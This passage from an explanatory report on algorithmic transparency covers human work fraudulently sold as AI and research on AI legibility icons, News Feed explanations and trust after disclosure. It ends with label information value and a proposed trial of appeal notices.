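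Forum posts are also a poor sample of applicants' experiences. People whose visas arrive on time have little reason to post, and Das and colleagues could not recover deleted messages. Applicants with unusual circumstances find few similar cases to compare with their own. Wrong guesses can do harm, because applicants who believe they have found the hidden criteria may tailor their applications to them, or even misrepresent their situation. This gives officers more to check and delays later applicants.

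Pooling would work better with complete records. In the case of CK, the woman refused a phone contract, the Austrian court's expert wanted a complete record of other people's scores from the same period. A campaign group could get close to this by asking everyone who applied in a given month to send in their letter, whatever the result.

### Human work sold as AI

All these methods look for software behind what seems to be human work. The opposite deception also happens. In 2025, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, announced charges against Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of Nate. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website without customers having to enter their address and card details. Prosecutors allege that people, mostly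 overseas, were secretly placing the orders by hand.

Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors. He had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors quoted by PhilSTAR Life said the app completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases automatically. Customers could hardly have noticed, because their parcels arrived whether or not the purchase was automated.

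The evidence was inside the company, on a dashboard that displayed Nate's automation rate. SC Media quotes the allegation that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret. One of his alleged excuses was that the rate was a trade secret. Companies often give that reason for refusing to explain an algorithm, and outsiders tend to take it as a sign that an algorithm exists.

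In August 2026, a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Block Bits, of fraud over a similar claim. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that he falsely told investors the company's automatic trading platform was up and running. His co-founder, who had reached a plea agreement, testified against him.

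## Does telling people that an algorithm is present help them?

Disclosure laws and outside investigations are worthwhile only if people benefit from knowing that an algorithm is present. Designers, who had to decide what a notice should contain, made some of the first attempts to find out whether people do.

*Researching AI Legibility through Design* (Lindley, Akmal and colleagues, 2020) draws on human-data interaction, the study of how people deal with the data they produce and the systems that process it. The paper distinguishes transparency, which means not hiding what a system does, from legibility, which means making it understandable. A company that publishes 400 pages of technical documentation may be transparent without being legible. The paper calls legibility "a necessary precursor to agency", meaning a person's capacity to act within a data system, for example by correcting errors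 or having data deleted.

People don't always need to know that an algorithm is present before they can act. They can have an error in their records corrected without knowing that software reads those records. The claim that people must identify an algorithm before it can be explained to them is also too strong. Nor does knowing about an algorithm guarantee that people can do much about it. A sign may tell them that a camera recognises faces, but those who object can only take another street.

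### Icons modelled on laundry labels

When the team, based at Lancaster University, searched image libraries for pictures of AI, it found mostly brains and robots. These encourage people to imagine a thinking machine and reveal nothing about the system in front of them. The team proposed small symbols that could appear in combination, like the washing instructions on clothes. They cover six things, illustrated here with an invented voice-controlled speaker:

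| Icon | What it tells the user | For the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the product uses AI | It uses AI to recognise speech |
| Processing location | Whether the AI runs on the device, elsewhere or both | It sends recordings to the company's servers |
| Learning scope | Whether the system is fixed, adapts with use, or also exchanges what it learns with other AI systems | It adapts with use |
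| Training provenance | Whether the training data are proprietary, public or the user's own | They include the user's own commands |
| Training data type | Whether the system learned from sound, images, locations or something else | Sound |
| Intrinsic labour | Whether using the product does work for its operator | Each command helps the company improve its product |

Lindley and colleagues left out bias because they wanted the icons to show facts and leave judgements to the user, much as a food label lists the sugar content without advising anyone what to eat. Intrinsic labour fits this plan badly, because they imagined a figure for the value an operator gains from each hour of use but did not work out how to calculate it.

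In a companion paper, *Signs of the Time*, Lindley, Akmal and colleagues (2020) put the icons on imaginary workplace notices about AI in the printers, toilets, computer suite and security cameras. None of the six icons shows what an AI system contributes to a decision, and the people who tested them soon asked for something close to that.

### What people made of the icons

*Legible AI by Design* (Pilling, Akmal and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, a card game that the team moved online during the pandemic. Participants matched icons to written descriptions and guessed which icons would apply to particular products. *Making AI-Infused Products and Services More Legible* (Pilling, Akmal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 47 people tried the first 17 icons and 45 tried a revised set of 21.

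People did best with familiar images, such as a loudspeaker for audio data and a map pin for location data, and found abstract shapes harder. The icon for a system that stops learning after its initial training had an arrow pointing right, which many people read as movement, so the designers replaced it with a closed shape. Participants often asked what "open data" meant, and the designers changed the wording to "auditable data". In the second round, several people matched every icon correctly, but the icons for how a system learns and where its training data came from still caused difficulty.

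Matching icons to descriptions is easier than working out what an icon on a product means. Participants could see all the icons and descriptions at once, and they grouped similar-looking icons before choosing among them. The first 17 icons formed five families. Someone who linked each family to the right group of descriptions and then paired them at random within it would get five right on average, because random pairing produces an average of one correct match per family, whatever its size. Good scores therefore show that the icons form a recognisable system, but someone who sees one on a doorbell has no list of descriptions to choose from.

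The workshops were more informative about what people wanted to know. Many participants asked why a product used AI before they cared how it worked, so the second set included icons for decisions made with AI's help. Participants considered the type of training data the most important category, and were especially concerned about systems trained on users' own data. The designers responded with a hierarchy that starts with the presence of AI and leaves technical details for those who want them. The Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) similarly wanted short, non-technical explanations that included the purpose of a recommendation.

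A few workshop participants said they would immediately turn off location permissions. This is weak evidence that icons change behaviour, because the participants were describing their intentions after a long guided discussion of AI.

### One message that reveals and explains

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment on how explanations of Facebook's News Feed affected people's beliefs about it. They compared four kinds. A "what" explanation revealed little more than that an algorithm was at work. A "how" explanation described the way it chose posts, a "why" explanation gave the reasons for having it, and an "objective" explanation described how the company developed and kept improving it. They then measured four outcomes:

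| Outcome | What participants had to judge | Did the explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How the system works | Yes, all of them did |
| Accountability | Whether the system is biased, and whether they can control what they see | Yes |
| Correctness | Whether the system's output is right | Less |
| Interpretability | Whether the system's behaviour is sensible and consistent | Less |

Lindley and colleagues also report that, in the study, "what" explanations seemed to make people feel better able to judge whether the algorithm was working correctly, and "how" explanations made them feel better able to interpret its influence. However, people who feel able to judge an algorithm can still judge it badly.

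Correctness was understandably harder to judge. To decide whether a feed is correct, people need to know which posts it left out and have some standard for which ones it should have included. A general description of the News Feed gives them neither. The applicant to the invented bank would have the same difficulty. She would learn about the algorithm from "A computer scored your application" and part of its rule from "you needed a score of 4", but she could not tell whether her score of 3 was right without seeing the record of her missed payment.

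*Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) proposes giving people more detail, such as a visual display of the model's parameters, so they can detect bias themselves. This detail might help some users, but lay people have misread visual explanations in other experiments.

In the Facebook experiment, someone who had never heard of the News Feed algorithm could learn from one short text that it existed and how it chose posts, so people need not identify an algorithm before it is explained to them. But the participants could skip that step only because the researchers already knew about the algorithm and chose to tell them.

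New information can also upset what people already believe. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied explanations of a machine-learning system that estimates mood. The explanations helped people who had no idea how the system worked, but people who already had a theory sometimes fixated on the system's flaws and lost confidence in it. Some loss of confidence was reasonable if the flaws were real. It is unclear which group a benefits claimant would resemble, because someone who blames a clerk has a theory about the decision but none about the software.

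### Helping people notice for themselves

Telling people that an algorithm is present can shape what they say about it, which is a problem for researchers who want to know how people experience it. Alvarado, Storms and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Foregrounding Algorithms*, when they asked lay people to help design better interfaces for recommendation systems. They addressed it with "sensitising activities", small exercises that draw attention to an algorithm without explaining how it works.

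In one project, 11 Facebook users kept a diary for the five days before a workshop. For each of the first five news items in their feed, they noted its position, its age, whether friends had reacted to it, and how well it matched their interests. Anyone who found yesterday's story above one from an hour ago could see that the feed was not chronological. The recruitment material avoided the word "algorithm", partly to avoid attracting people who were already critical of algorithms.

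At the workshop, participants picked three items whose position stood out. A moderator mentioned that Facebook calculates a relevance score for each item, and the group guessed what went into it. They designed new features at a second workshop two weeks later. One participant said the diary had made them "think more consciously, for once" about what they saw.

The team used a quicker method with the 18 YouTube viewers described earlier, opening each interview with questions such as whether the person knew that YouTube recommended videos. Asking this reveals that YouTube recommends videos, so it can prepare someone for a design exercise but can't measure what they knew beforehand. *Sensitizing for Algorithms* (Storms and Alvarado, 2024) describes a third version, an online questionnaire. People looked for a film to watch the following weekend on their usual streaming service, then answered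 questions about its recommendations.

Alvarado and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the exercises, and they accept that the method needs further evaluation. The diary still has a good rationale, because it recreates the comparisons through which many Facebook users discovered the filter themselves.

The same diary method would be hard to use for public decisions. Storms and Alvarado point out that people affected by credit scores or hiring software often never use the system themselves. A claimant who receives a single letter has nothing to record in a diary. An advice centre could instead show claimants a stack of anonymised letters and ask them what they noticed.

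### When disclosure lowers trust

Organisations may worry that people will trust them less if they disclose that they use an algorithm. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who did not. The effect appeared for professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, and rewording the disclosure did not remove it. But trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

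Whether lower trust is a harm depends partly on whether the earlier trust was justified. Suppose clerks at a benefits office get 10% of decisions wrong, its software gets 5% wrong, and each handles half the cases. A claimant who doesn't know which handled her case should expect a 7.5% chance of error. If she learns from a notice that it was the software, she should trust the decision slightly more. But if the software gets 20% wrong, her estimate before the notice should be 15%, and she should trust the decision less after reading it. She can't make either adjustment without some idea of the error rates, and a notice that only discloses the software doesn't include them.

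People who lose trust in work regardless of its quality are therefore adjusting badly, at least if trust means confidence that the result is right. But people also trust others to make an effort. A student who believed that her professor had read her essay closely may reasonably think less of the professor after learning that AI graded it, even if the mark was fair. The refused loan applicant may likewise stop believing that somebody considered her circumstances, and she is better off knowing if nobody did.

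The results also suggest that voluntary disclosure will be rare, because an organisation that discloses its use of an algorithm loses trust it could have kept by staying silent, unless somebody exposed it. A legal duty to disclose reduces the advantage of staying silent, but only if regulators catch organisations that ignore the duty.

Sometimes a label makes little difference. In another experiment published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and others saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the AI label did not make the arguments significantly less persuasive. That is reasonable if people were judging the arguments on their merits, but it also suggests that labels may not protect people from misleading arguments.

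### If everything carries a label

A label that says "uses AI" would become almost useless if nearly every product carried it. Information theory can put a number on the loss. If a share pᵢ of products carries label i, the average information a reader gets from the label is

−Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If half of all products carry the label and half do not, it provides one bit. If 99% carry it, it provides only 0.08 bits.

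Even if every organisation used algorithms, it would still be useful to label which of the six roles described earlier an algorithm plays, from retrieving data to deciding alone. If 90% of systems only retrieved data and each of the other five roles accounted for 2%, the label would provide 0.70 bits of information, almost nine times as much as the "uses AI" label. If all six roles were equally common, it would provide 2.58 bits.

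These figures measure what an attentive reader could learn, but people who see dozens of notices a day may stop reading them, as many do with cookie requests. More detailed labels also take longer to read. Lindley and colleagues are wary of treating food labels as a model. Food labels do change what people buy, though not always as intended, and salt is much easier to measure than most properties of an AI system.

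*The process of gaining an AI Legibility mark* (Pilling, Akmal and colleagues, 2020) explores vague labels through a design fiction, an invented story written like a research paper. In it, Lancaster's council puts up a single sign saying that a market square has AI-enhanced security. The sign doesn't mention that the cameras recognise people's faces and the way they walk, or that microphones record sound. The vendor refuses to reveal more, but an imaginary certification body still gives the system a middle grade, based mostly on incomplete information. The story illustrates the risk that people may take a mark for disclosing an algorithm as a sign that the algorithm is safe, though it is not evidence of how real residents would react.

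A label that states the algorithm's role can also mislead, because the organisation writes it. The Dutch city's register described Avola as decision support, but readers could not tell how often caseworkers departed from Avola's advice. A better notice for the housing claimant might read: "Our software recommended refusing your claim, and an official agreed. Officials reject about 3% of its recommendations." He would then have a reason to ask whether the official had looked into the joint account.

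### Do notices lead to more challenges?

There is very little evidence that notices help people overturn bad decisions. Rader and colleagues measured beliefs, the Lancaster workshops tested comprehension, and Schilke and Reimann measured trust, but none of them followed anyone through an appeal. Many of the Facebook users interviewed in 2013 tried to influence their feeds after learning about the filter, but changing a setting is much easier than contesting a refusal. Stewart's collection of legal disputes can't show whether notices help, because it contains only cases in which someone had already discovered the algorithm.

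Where the law does not already require a notice, an office that sends many refusals could test whether one helps. It would add a sentence about its software to half the letters, chosen at random, and count the successful appeals per 1,000 letters in each group. Comparing the share of appeals that succeed would be misleading. Suppose 1,000 letters without the notice lead to 50 appeals, of which 20 succeed, while 1,000 letters with it lead to 80 appeals, of which 28 succeed. The success rate falls from 40% to 35%, but eight more people get their decision reversed.

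The office would need about 5,700 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A third group could receive the notice with an explanation, to test whether the explanation adds anything. The notice might also reduce appeals, if people assume that a computer doesn't make mistakes or that there is no point in arguing with one.
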